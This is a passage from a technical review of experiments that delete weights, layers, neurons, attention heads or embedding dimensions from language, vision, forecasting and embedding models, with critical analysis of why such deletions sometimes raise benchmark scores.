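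Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, did the same with BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, but trained no weights. Even the new final layer had random weights with a mask applied. Across eleven tasks, performance was comparable to fine-tuning, and it was usually best when training began with 3% to 10% of the weights deleted. Their work drew on Zhou and colleagues (2019), who had found that applying masks to a network is a form of training it.

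### Deleting whole layers

A mask over the layers of a language model has only a few dozen on/off entries, compared with tens of millions in a mask over BERT's weights, yet it can change accuracy a great deal. A deleted layer adds nothing to the residual stream. *TELL-TALE* (Naim, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents Task-Aware Layer Elimination (TALE), a method for searching over these masks.

TALE deletes each layer in turn, measures accuracy on a validation set, and permanently removes the layer whose absence gives the highest accuracy. It then repeats the search on the shortened network and stops when accuracy has fallen 8% below the original. The user can keep the most accurate network found, or the shortest one that roughly matches the original's accuracy. Naim and colleagues used 500 to 1,500 validation examples per task.

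Their most striking result is on GSM8K-Hard, which contains GSM8K mathematics problems with more than five premises. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.0% of them correctly with all 32 layers and 59.0% without the third layer. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after deletion for five of the nine benchmarks.

| | GSM8K-Hard | MATH500 | MMLU | ARC-Easy | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0 → 59.0 | 25.4 → 28.2 | 48.8 → 53.8 | 89.0 → 90.4 | 85.4 → 85.9 |
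| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.8 → 61.8 | 31.0 → 38.2 | 68.1 → 71.0 | 90.0 → 93.2 | 81.9 → 83.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.0 → 33.0 | 19.0 → 28.0 | 39.4 → 40.8 | 83.8 → 85.6 | 81.3 → 84.4 |
| Lucie 7B | 32.0 → 39.0 | 21.0 → 26.1 | 13.0 → 54.0 | 74.4 → 75.8 | 53.0 → 74.0 |

A 20-point gain is too large to be an artifact of picking the best result from 32 layers. The third layer was also selected whether the search used 200, 500 or 1,000 validation examples. Gains of a point or two are less certain, although Naim and colleagues report that the improvements persist with a different split of the data.

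The best mask differs from task to task, evidently even when the tasks are similar. Mathematics tests benefited mostly from deleting early or middle layers, and knowledge tests from deleting later ones. Naim and colleagues also tried a shared mask for four commonsense and science tests. They based it on their searches for the shortest acceptable network, not the most accurate, and deleted the four layers that at least three quarters of those searches on these tests had selected. Llama's accuracy rose by 0.8 points on ARC-Easy but fell by 0.9 on ARC-Challenge, 3.6 on Winogrande and 7.5 on CommonsenseQA.

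#### Choosing layers without the task's scores

The gains depend on using the task's own scores to choose what to delete. Another common pruning criterion is similarity, which selects layers that change their input very little. When Naim and colleagues used similarity to guide the search, the search deleted two layers and Llama's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 79.5% to 58.5%.

They say that perplexity also fails as a guide, but the table they cite gives perplexities and no task accuracies. Perplexity changes little for Llama (24.6 to 24.9 on Wikipedia text) and clearly improves for Lucie (46.1 to 36.4).

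Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, provide the missing comparison for an older model, Llama 2 7B. They deleted four layers using each of two criteria that ignore the task. Choosing layers by similarity reduced average accuracy on four benchmarks from 72.3% to 68.2%. Choosing layers that neither amplify nor dampen errors from earlier layers reduced it to 65.1%, even though the second choice gave better perplexity (7.9 against 8.5). Each benchmark had 300 questions, so the difference in accuracy is only suggestive.

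Basu and colleagues also deleted 31 of the layers one at a time and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Even the least harmful deletion raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5.69, so none of them helped, as the slope argument predicts for text that resembles the training data.

### Answer format and the gain in mathematics

Choosing which of 32 layers to delete takes five bits of information, which is too little to contain a method for solving mathematics problems, so Llama must already have had the ability that the deletion revealed. The intact network may have reasoned badly, or it may have reasoned well but failed to present its answer in the required form.

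The second possibility is serious because of how Naim and colleagues scored answers. Their prompt asks for a step-by-step solution with the final number after four hash signs, but they stopped generation after 200 tokens, so a correct solution that ran longer would be cut off before its final number.

Worked examples in the prompt show a model how long a solution should be and how to end it. With eight of them, the intact Llama scored 60.7% on GSM8K-Hard, about the same as the shortened network without any, and TALE found no layer worth deleting. On MATH500, a harder set of problems, deleting one layer still raised accuracy from 44% to 49%. Worked examples may also help a model reason, so this comparison doesn't prove that the gain from deleting layers came from changes in format.

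The starting scores are suspicious too. On a second split, the intact Llama scored 15.1% on GSM8K-Hard instead of 39.0%, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 7.9% instead of 43.8%. Most scores on this split are multiples of 1/89, which suggests that the test had only 89 questions. Sampling noise would then be about five points, far too little to explain these differences. Qwen2.5 7B also solved 62.8% of the multilingual problems in Punglia and colleagues' tests, with worked examples and a higher token limit. Its 7.9% score in English is probably due more to unfinished or unreadable answers than to faulty arithmetic.

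On multiple-choice tests, Naim and colleagues allowed only a single token for the answer, so a model that began its reply with "The" instead of "B" got no credit. Lucie's 13% on MMLU is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to answer with a letter. Much of its 41-point gain must come from answering with a letter more often.

Format does not explain all of the improvement. Naim and colleagues also scored Llama by comparing the probabilities it gave to the listed options, so the form of its reply didn't matter. On Winogrande, a test with two options per question, the intact network scored 75.9% this way and only 53.8% when it had to write the answer. Deletion still raised the probability-based scores by 3.0 points on Winogrande, 4.4 on CommonsenseQA and 5.2 on BoolQ. The same check isn't possible for open-ended mathematics, which has no list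 of options. The score there most likely jumped from 39% to 59% because more solutions finished within the token limit and in the right form. Naim and colleagues could test this by reporting how many answers hit the limit or lacked a final number.

### Deletion after fine-tuning, and in a single-task network

Naim and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on the target task before searching for layers to delete. They used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights. The table gives accuracy in percent and gains in percentage points.

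| | Original network | Gain from deletion | Fine-tuned network | Gain from deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 54.87 | 5.03 | 63.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Winogrande | 53.83 | 2.84 | 85.00 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 72.20 | 3.10 | 81.88 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 15.07 | 22.01 | 42.70 | 8.16 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, MMLU | 31.48 | 8.50 | 44.87 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Winogrande | 49.86 | 2.02 | 50.43 | 0.06 |

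Fine-tuning reduced the gain from deletion in all six cases but never eliminated it. If deletion helps through domain adaptation or better formatting, fine-tuning should reduce the gain, because it teaches a network the target's content and its answer format. The remaining gain on MMLU is small enough that selection could explain it, and LoRA may also not have reached the best possible fit.

Deleting layers before fine-tuning, rather than after, gave mixed results. Llama did better than with fine-tuning alone on Winogrande (87.1% against 85.0%) and GSM8K (54.0% against 42.7%). On CommonsenseQA and both MMLU comparisons, deleting layers first made no difference or lowered the score by at most 1.1 points. In those cases, fine-tuning alone could evidently make the supposedly harmful layers harmless.

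If layers do harm only because they serve other tasks, a network trained on a single task should have no harmful layers. Naim and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch only to predict a linear function's output for a new input, given several example inputs and outputs. They report that several layers were redundant and that some degraded performance. This would count against domain adaptation as the only explanation, but the evidence they show is thin. It is a plot of the predictions read out after each layer for the single function *f*(*x*) = *x*. A prediction can get worse after one layer because that layer computes something the next layer uses, so the plot doesn't show that deleting the layer would improve the final output. A layer can also do harm on one function while helping on average across the training distribution.

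Their search for a cause inside the large models has the same limitation. They estimated how much information about the correct answer a trained classifier could extract after each layer, and found sharp drops at many layers. TALE had deleted some of these layers, and deleting them raised the estimate at the next layer. But deleting every layer with a drop led to very poor performance, so a drop alone does not show that a layer is harmful.

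### Deleting the most influential neurons

In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) used only ten examples of the target task to choose which neurons to delete. They suspected that some neurons produce confident answers by relying on correlations that hold in other data but not in the target data. They removed the most influential neurons, whereas pruning usually removes the least important ones.

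They measured influence with integrated gradients. Let *M*(*α*) be the network's highest output score for a question when the weights of one neuron are multiplied by *α*. The neuron's influence is

∫₀¹ *M*′(*α*) d*α* = *M*(1) − *M*(0),

which is simply the amount by which the top score falls when that neuron is deleted. They approximated the integral by adding up gradients at several values of *α*. The top score belongs to whatever answer the network favours, right or wrong, so this step needs no labels.

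They averaged each neuron's influence over the ten examples. Then, in one layer at a time, they deleted the 5% of neurons with the highest average, then 10%, and so on up to 40%. For the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B, this gives 256 settings. They kept the setting with the highest accuracy on the same ten examples, which does require labels. The table gives that setting's test accuracy in percent.

| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | BoolQ | SST-2 | NLI | COPA |
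|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 44.90 | 70.52 | 88.63 | 63.11 | 70.80 |
| Random neurons deleted | 44.10 | 70.51 | 88.65 | 63.22 | 66.00 |
| Influential neurons deleted | 49.68 | 78.12 | 93.54 | 63.78 | 74.40 |

The larger gains are not sampling noise, since the test sets are large (BoolQ's, for example, has about 3,270 questions). The choice of examples also made little difference. Across five random sets of ten examples, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on BoolQ had a standard deviation of 0.65 points.

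The random control is less convincing. Ali and colleagues do not say how many random neurons they deleted or from which layers. In three newer models, random deletion changed accuracy by at most 0.04 points on any test, which is surprisingly little if it removed as much of a layer as the main method did. They also appear not to have searched for the best random deletion. A fair control would try deleting random neurons from each layer at each percentage, then keep the setting that did best on the ten examples.

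It is also unclear how the search could identify a good setting from ten examples. Ten examples allow only eleven possible scores, so many of the 256 settings must tie, and the published algorithm has no rule for breaking ties. Llama 3.1 8B did best on BoolQ (85.3%, up from 75.2%) with ten examples that the intact network already got right. If the search used those examples, no setting could have scored higher than the intact network, and the accuracy check could only have screened out harmful deletions.

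Ali and colleagues call these neurons domain-specific, but they did not test the shortened networks in a domain where the neurons should be useful. A neuron that pushes the network towards a default answer, such as "yes" on BoolQ, would also rank as influential. Deleting it could raise accuracy by correcting a bias towards that answer. Counting the "yes" and "no" answers before and after deletion would reveal such a shift.

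### Layer deletion across image datasets

An image classifier's final layer can only choose among the given classes, so answer format is not an issue. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, deleted layers from several image classifiers and tested them on ImageNet and 12 other datasets, including tissue samples, satellite images and plankton. They removed whole layers, or only the attention or MLP parts, starting with those that changed their input least on 512 unlabelled images. The target data affected only which type of component they deleted and how many.

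Deleting layers did not help on ImageNet when the networks kept their original final layers. DINOv2, which has 40 layers, scored 86.53% intact, 86.52% without two layers and 85.67% without eight. The much shallower ViT-Base lost seven points when one layer was deleted.

On the other datasets, they froze the network and trained a new final layer for five passes through the data. Deleting eight MLPs from DINOv2 seemed to raise average accuracy from 82.0% to 87.5%, but much of that gain came from one small dataset of breast tumour images, where accuracy rose from 41.7% to 85.0%. With only 192 training images, the intact network's final layer had not finished learning and gave every image the same label. The gain was between 1.2 and 1.7 points by a median-based estimate, which a few extreme datasets cannot distort.

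For a fairer comparison, Viespoli and Nanni chose the best configuration for each dataset on validation images, then trained the final layers of both the intact and the shortened network for 20 passes. Deletion raised average test accuracy by 1.0 points for DINOv2 and lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3 points for the other three networks, so most of the earlier improvement came from the final layer learning faster. When they deleted random parts instead, average accuracy fell in all ten configurations they tried.

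Two of the datasets test how well such a choice works under new conditions. In the plankton dataset, the training and validation images come from one instrument and the test images from another. In the satellite dataset, the training and test images show different regions. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the intact network and the chosen configuration.

| | Plankton, new instrument | Satellite images, new regions |
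|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 54.32 → 60.39 | 63.81 → 61.22 |
| DINOv3 | 68.56 → 60.93 | 63.28 → 65.27 |
| SwinV2 | 66.82 → 54.15 | 62.05 → 61.72 |
| ViT-Base | 32.66 → 27.79 | 48.15 → 41.27 |

Accuracy fell in six of the eight cases, and the average change across all eight was a drop of 3.4 points. On the ten datasets without such a shift, no network lost two points or more. Deletions chosen on one kind of data can therefore fail on another, as fine-tuned weights can.

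## How surplus copies of a signal can degrade it

DINOv2 classified ImageNet pictures almost exactly as well after two of its 40 layers were removed. Redundancy would explain why removing them did so little harm, but Mishra's second explanation for the Chronos forecasts works only if redundancy can make removal helpful. Extra copies of a signal usually improve an estimate, just as the average of four thermometer readings is more accurate than one reading, so removing a copy can help only if something else goes wrong.

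### When removing a copy helps

Suppose a network has to estimate a signal *s* with mean zero and variance 1, and *m* components each carry a noisy copy of it, *s* + *n*ᵢ. The noise terms have variance *v* and are independent of the signal and of each other. The readout multiplies every copy by the same weight *w* and adds up the results. Its expected squared error is

(1 − *mw*)² + *mw*²*v*.

The first term is the error from making the signal too weak or too strong, and the second is the noise that gets through. Training minimises the sum by setting *w* = 1/(*m* + *v*), which leaves an error of *v*/(*m* + *v*). Every additional copy lowers this error.

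Now test the network on a target domain where the noise has variance *u*. The readout keeps the weight it learned in training. With all the copies, the error is (1 − *mw*)² + *mw*²*u*. With one copy set to zero, it is (1 − (*m* − 1)*w*)² + (*m* − 1)*w*²*u*. Subtracting the first from the second and using 1/*w* = *m* + *v* gives the change caused by the removal:

*w*²(2*v* + 1 − *u*).

Removing a copy therefore helps only if the target noise *u* is greater than 2*v* + 1, where *v* is the training noise. On the training data, where *u* = *v*, the change is *w*²(*v* + 1), which is always positive.

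With four copies and a training noise of 1, the weight is 0.2. The table shows the error as more copies are removed, at the training noise and at a target noise of 4.

| Copies removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 1 (training) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Noise 4 (target) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

On the target data, removing one copy lowers the error from 0.68 to 0.64, and removing a second raises it back to 0.68. In general, removing *k* copies helps only if *u* is greater than 2*v* + *k*.

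The number of copies *m* does not appear in this condition and affects only the size of the change, through *w*². With 100 copies instead of four, removing one would change the error about 400 times less, whether for better or worse. Removing a redundant copy is therefore harmless, but it helps only because of the higher noise on the target data.

The surplus copy would reduce the error even on the target data if the readout were fitted to the target noise. Such a readout would have an error of 0.50 with four copies, each weighted 1/8, and 0.57 with three. The trained readout gives the copies too much weight, and deleting one is a crude way to reduce their total weight. Mishra's two explanations are therefore similar. Both require target data that differ from the training data, and both predict that the same removal does harm on the training data. One difference is that removing any of the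 copies would help here, whereas in domain adaptation the gain comes from removing particular features.

Real components probably share some of their noise, because they process the same input. If the four copies are identical, including their noise, removing one helps once the target noise exceeds about 1.3, rather than 3. The removal has the same effect as scaling a single feature down by a quarter. At a target noise of 4, it lowers the error from 1.25 to 0.95, while raising the error on the training data only from 0.50 to 0.53. Removing a redundant copy can therefore be a gentler correction than deleting a feature that exists only once.

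### Attention, normalisation and interference

A transformer does more than add copies with fixed weights, and surplus activity could weaken a signal in other ways. Training compensates for these effects on average, so they are most likely to cause harm on unusual data. Direct measurements exist mainly for normalisation.

#### Attention spread over surplus entries

Because a head's attention weights add up to one, surplus entries take weight away from the relevant one. If the relevant entry's score is higher by *g* than those of *n* surplus entries, its weight is

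*e*ᵍ/(*e*ᵍ + *n*).

With *g* = 3, the relevant entry gets a weight of 0.67 among 10 surplus entries but only 0.17 among 100. This dilution weakens the signal if the surplus entries are noisier or carry different information, but does no damage if they carry the same information, because the head then averages over equivalent copies. A component that makes many entries look relevant could cause harmful dilution, and removing it would then restore weight to the relevant entry.

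Mishra's suggestion that redundancy degrades the cross-attention signal could refer to this effect. Testing it would require comparing the attention weights before and after removing the features.

#### Normalisation

Normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard length, so a component that lengthens the stream shrinks everything else in it. Copies of a signal lengthen the stream especially strongly, because vectors that point the same way add their full lengths.

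Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived how this affects the logit of the correct next token, the raw score that the network later converts into a probability. Let *ℓ* be the original logit, *d* the part of it that comes directly from the ablated head, and *ρ* the length of the stream before ablation divided by its length afterwards. If no other component reacts and the replacement output contributes nothing, the logit changes by

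(*ρ* − 1)*ℓ* − *ρd*.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.2 of it, and removing the head shortens the stream so that *ρ* = 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and removing the head subtracts about 0.20, so the logit rises by 0.10 even though the head's contribution was positive.

Rushing and Nanda measured this for one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The stream became shorter on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the last layer, where only the final normalisation could respond, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been contributing to it. Across many layers and models, the rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution. They consider this figure rough because they had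 to limit each token's percentage to the range 0 to 100 to get a usable average.

Rescaling at the output multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it cannot by itself move the right answer ahead of a wrong one. It makes the network more confident, which lowers the loss where the network is right and raises it where it is wrong. In Chronos, it would concentrate probability on fewer bins and narrow the spread of the sample paths, which would improve CRPS only if the original forecasts were too uncertain. Rescaling in earlier layers can have other effects because it changes the input to all later layers.

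#### Interference between features

Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If the directions of two features are unit vectors with cosine similarity *c*, and the features have strengths *a*₁ and *a*₂, projecting the activity onto the first direction gives *a*₁ + *ca*₂, so the second feature adds an error of *ca*₂ to the reading of the first. If the second feature is useless on the target data, removing it makes that reading more accurate.

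Random overlap would hardly matter for single features in Chronos. The squared cosine between two random directions in 1,024 dimensions averages 1/1,024. If 64 features are active at strength 1, the other 63 add noise with a variance of about 0.06 to the reading of any one feature, and removing one of them reduces that variance by only about 0.001. Removing a feature would make a visible difference only if it overlapped strongly with the useful ones.

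Yıldırım looked for superposition in PatchTST by changing the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. A larger dictionary should separate overlapping features and so preserve the forecasts better. Increasing the dictionary from half as many features as neurons to four times as many changed the forecast error by only 0.2% on average. Multiplying each of the most active features by five also barely changed the forecasts. These results are evidence against strong superposition in that model, but the model had a single layer with at most 256 neurons, and one the size of Chronos could behave differently.

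### Redundancy in forecasting models

*Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* uses zero ablation to test how much can be removed from five large pretrained forecasting models, including Chronos and its successor Chronos-Bolt. In all five, removing middle layers changed the forecasts less than removing the first or last layers.

To remove individual heads, the paper ranks them by their weights alone. A head compares two positions in the input using a matrix *M* derived from its weights. If *σ*₁ is the largest singular value of *M*, the stable rank is

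Σ *σ*ᵢ² / *σ*₁².

The stable rank is close to 1 if one direction dominates the comparison, and higher if many directions matter about equally. The paper argues that heads with a low stable rank tend to focus sharply on a few positions, while those with a high stable rank tend to average broadly. In many of the layers that tolerated removal best, removing the heads with a high stable rank first worked better. The number of heads removed from each of these layers was the most that could be removed from that layer alone while keeping the benchmark error within 1% of the original.

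The table shows the results of removing heads from several layers at once, along with some MLPs. The benchmark, GIFT-Eval, has 97 combinations of dataset, sampling frequency and forecast length. MASE is a scaled version of the average absolute error, and lower is better.

| | Heads removed | MLPs removed | Change in MASE | Change in CRPS | Combinations with lower MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 28% | 2 | +6.1% | +5.9% | 12 |
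| Toto | 29% | 0 | +3.5% | +3.6% | 30 |
| Toto | 43% | 0 | +10.1% | +10.0% | 14 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 28% | 6 | +4.2% | +0.2% | 27 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 42% | 6 | +10.7% | +6.4% | 11 |

Removing more than a quarter of the heads raised average error in every case, but surprisingly little. MASE still fell in between 11 and 30 of the 97 combinations. This is weak evidence that some heads were harmful, because if the effects of removal vary around a small average increase in error, some will be decreases. The improvements in Chronos-Bolt are also hard to attribute to a change of domain, because its published version had been trained on the GIFT-Eval data.

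Whether removing heads appears to improve a model can depend on the error metric. Removing 29% of Toto's heads raised MASE by 3.5% but lowered a measure based on squared errors by 38%. Squaring gives extreme errors a very large weight, so the most likely reason is that a few very inaccurate forecasts became less extreme while the typical forecast got slightly worse.

#### Whether the heads are copies

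Components can be unimportant without duplicating one another. When the researchers removed the same share of heads from TimesFM at random, the example forecasts lost their structure, so the heads are not interchangeable.

A measurement on the original Chronos is also evidence against duplication. For each layer, the paper calculates how many different directions the heads' outputs span, on a scale from 1 if all the outputs are parallel to 12 if all are perpendicular. The middle layers scored highest, which the paper interprets as a sign of redundancy, but by its own definition a higher score means that the heads are less alike. The middle layers seem to contain heads whose outputs differ but have little effect on the forecast, which would explain without duplication why removing them is harmless.

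This tolerance is consistent with the large rise in error that Mishra found halfway through the encoder, because deleting a layer leaves intact what the earlier layers added to the residual stream.

#### Heads behind typical failures

Chronos often forecasts by repeating a stretch of its input, even when the series continues differently. The paper also traces this failure to particular heads, which focus sharply on the matching earlier points. Removing 32% of the heads, starting with those whose attention was most spread out, left the copying intact. Removing a single sharply focused head stopped the copying but made the forecasts much worse. Copying is useful for any series that repeats itself, so the heads that cause this failure also support good forecasts.

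In another example, Chronos predicted a nearly constant value for solar power data, and neither removing the broad heads nor removing a sharp one corrected this. If broad attention were diluting the useful signal, removing a third of the heads should have made some forecasts visibly better. The examples show little change, which is weak evidence against the attention explanation, though the paper gives no error figures for these ablations.

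### Text embeddings with harmful dimensions

Text embeddings, the vectors that search engines use to compare texts, offer a simpler test. Researchers can delete a dimension from the query and document vectors and run the search again. The search score comes directly from these vectors, so no later layer can compensate for the missing dimension.

Researchers had already found that trained networks spread the same information over many neurons. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) tested random subsets of a layer's neurons in image classifiers. In one classifier, a random 10% of the neurons gave a representation more than 90% similar to the full layer's, and classifiers trained on random subsets could come close to the full layer's accuracy. However, each subset got a newly trained readout. In the example with four copies, refitting the readout after a deletion gives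 an error of 0.25 on the training data, compared with 0.28 for the old readout. Retraining therefore shows that the remaining neurons still contain the information, but not that the original network works without the others.

Text embeddings can lose many of their dimensions and still perform well, even without retraining. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, deleted a random half of the dimensions in six models, and performance in search and classification fell by less than 10% on average. The effect of removing dimensions varies greatly between models. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), two large models classified texts almost as well with only eight dimensions, 0.2% of the total, while E5-large lost about 13 points when reduced to 128 dimensions.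 Some embedding models are trained so that users can shorten their vectors. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026), in *To MRL or not to MRL*, found that this training clearly helps only when users remove 80% or more of the dimensions.

#### Removing one dimension at a time

In their 2025 study, Takeshita and colleagues also deleted every dimension individually. The table shows the percentage of dimensions whose removal raised the average score.

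| | Dimensions | Search | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 768 | 77% | 32% |
| Contriever | 768 | 65% | 52% |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 30% | 42% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 65% | 47% |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 30% | 47% |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 27% | 36% |

Takeshita and colleagues call these dimensions degrading, and suggest that random deletion does little damage to embeddings because it removes harmful and useful dimensions together. But each dimension has a tiny effect: on the classification tasks, E5-large scored between about 0.714 and 0.715 whichever one was removed. Even if no dimension were harmful, chance variation would make removal seem to help in roughly half the cases, and the table's percentages fall both above and below 50%.

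No dimension counted as degrading in all 13 search datasets, but more than 20% of MPNet's dimensions did in five. Chance could also produce this result. If each dimension had a 40% chance of counting as degrading in each dataset, independently across datasets, about 22% would do so in exactly five.

Deleting the degrading dimensions together is a better test than deleting them one at a time, because many small gains should add up if they are real. Sentence-T5's search performance kept rising as more of these dimensions were deleted. Contriever's performance fell, although more slowly than under ordinary truncation, and nearly two thirds of its dimensions had seemed harmful individually. Takeshita and colleagues apparently selected and tested the dimensions on the same datasets, so the gain for Sentence-T5 could also be partly due to selection.

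A few dimensions had larger effects in E5-Mistral. Removing the 32 dimensions with unusually high or low average values gave a search score of 0.651, compared with 0.626 after removing 32 others. Normalisation could explain this gain. Cosine similarity divides by the vectors' lengths, so a large value that is nearly the same for every text makes the vectors longer without helping to tell the texts apart. Takeshita and colleagues did not test this explanation.

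They tested whether correlated dimensions explain the tolerance to truncation. They trained two encoders, saved checkpoints during training, and compared the average correlation between dimensions with the performance kept after deleting half of them. They found no strong relationship and concluded that this kind of redundancy was not the reason. In the T5 encoder, however, the average correlation stayed close to 0.09 throughout, so the experiment could hardly have revealed an effect there. They say it is still unknown what causes some dimensions to degrade performance.

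#### Truncating a language model's last layer

Takeshita and colleagues also halved the final internal vector of two language models just before the step that predicts the next token. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 68% to 58–59% on multiple-choice questions, but from 76% to about 1% on grade-school mathematics. A multiple-choice answer depends on one prediction, while a written solution depends on hundreds, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the rest.

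Every truncated version of both models scored exactly 50.07% on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. This is probably the score for declaring every question unanswerable, since about half of them are. A damaged network that always gives this answer can look robust, which may be why Llama seemed to keep 97% of its performance.

#### Choosing dimensions for each query

Deleting dimensions helps more when the choice of dimensions depends on the query. *Statistical Foundations of DIME* (D'Erasmo, Campagnano and colleagues, 2026) derives when deletion should help. It treats a query's embedding as the user's true information need *θ* plus noise of variance *ε*² in each dimension. Keeping dimension *i* adds an expected squared error of *ε*², while setting it to zero adds *θ*ᵢ², so the dimension is worth keeping only if *θ*ᵢ² is greater than *ε*².

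Unlike in the case of the copies, removal can help here even when the training and target data do not differ. The rule allows each dimension a weight of either 1 or 0, but the best weight is *θ*ᵢ²/(*θ*ᵢ² + *ε*²), which gives a lower error than either keeping or deleting the dimension. A single set of trained weights cannot provide the best weight for every query, because *θ* changes from query to query. Deleting dimensions therefore helps to the extent that it approximates the best weights.

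D'Erasmo and colleagues estimate *θ*ᵢ² by multiplying the query's embedding by that of a document likely to be relevant, which is either found in a first search or written by a language model. For TAS-B, an embedding model, keeping between 52% and 60% of the dimensions on average raised nDCG from 0.685 to between 0.702 and 0.720 on one benchmark. For another model, ANCE, the method kept 93% of the dimensions and the score hardly changed. The gain comes partly from information in the extra document that the query's embedding lacks, and not only from discarding noise.

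Supervision increases the gains further. In *Learning to Select*, Wu, Zhang and Nie (2026) trained a small network to predict which dimensions to keep for each query, using labels that marked which documents were relevant. On SciFact, a test of searching for scientific evidence, this raised the GritLM model's nDCG from 0.786 to 0.906 while keeping only 40% of the dimensions. They describe the method as removing harmful redundancy.

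Two of their comparisons suggest that the labels contribute more to the gain than removing dimensions does. Keeping the query's largest dimensions, which requires no labels, raised nDCG by at most 0.013 across all models and datasets. An adapter that was trained on the same kind of labels, and that transforms the vectors but keeps all their dimensions, reached 0.883 on SciFact. For GritLM, the network that chooses the dimensions has about 17 million weights, so this is another case of training a mask. The dimensions it drops for one query are also often useful for others, so the gain is closer to domain adaptation for a single query than to the removal of surplus copies.

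### Later components that overcorrect

Inside a network, later components can make up for part of a loss. Rushing and Nanda measure this self-repair on the logit of the correct next token:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 to a token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the self-repair were greater than 0.5, the network would predict the token better without the head.

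Rushing and Nanda found such overcorrection on individual tokens. They ablated every attention head of Pythia-1B, one at a time, on a million tokens of its own training data. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's contribution. But on average it was incomplete, so removing these heads lowered the correct logit. This agrees with the slope argument. Removing a head would improve results on a test set made up mostly of overcorrected cases.

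Part of this self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier heads write. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit and later neurons subtract 0.7*x* in response. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. Removal would raise the logit only if the neurons subtracted more than *x*. A few neurons often account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined.

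#### Reaction or constant opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later components credited with "repair" were working against the signal all along, rather than switching on when something is missing. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried much of the answer. They then varied the strength *λ* of this signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer), and measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer.

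A component that switches on in an emergency should stay at its usual level until the signal drops far enough. Ahmad and colleagues instead found that contributions followed a straight line,

contribution = *c* + *γλ*,

with constants *c* and *γ* for each component (*c* can also differ between true and false statements). Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and in 52 of these it was negative, so their support for the right answer grew as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ well, which is good evidence for a gradual response within this range.

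Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change they examined, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures measure different things, because Rushing and Nanda removed a head's contribution, which usually shortens the residual stream, while Ahmad and colleagues replaced a signal with its opposite, which need not change the stream's length.

The main signal still helped the models despite this constant opposition, since reversing it reduced their overall preference for the right answer by 53% to 57%. The experiment was unlikely to find a signal whose removal helps, because Ahmad and colleagues had selected neurons that supported the right answer. Removing a signal would help only if later components opposed it more strongly than it contributed directly.

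#### Components whose effect depends on others

Ablations that remove one component at a time can also miss backup components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) first removes the main heads for a task and then looks for other heads whose removal has become more damaging. The test task was completing sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Removing the main heads while holding the backup heads at fixed outputs sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name. Adding the backups to the known circuit cut a measure of how much the circuit leaves out from 0.47 to 0.24.

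An informal experiment described in an online forum found that some heads in GPT-Neo, another language model, went from harmful to useful when a different head was removed. The input was a sequence of ten random tokens followed by the same ten again. In the second half, four heads in one layer attended to the token that had followed the current token the first time, which is the correct prediction. Removing any one of three of these heads lowered the loss, while removing the fourth raised it. Once the fourth was gone, removing the other three also raised the loss.

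The forum post suggests that the model uses the three heads' outputs differently once the fourth is missing. But the three heads can be surplus while the fourth is present and useful once it is gone even if the model always adds their outputs in the same way. Suppose the ideal total is 1, the fourth head contributes 1, and the other three contribute 0.1 each. The total is 1.3, with a squared error of 0.09. Removing one of the three lowers the error to 0.04. Removing the fourth head instead raises it to 0.49, and then removing one of the three raises it further, to 0.64.

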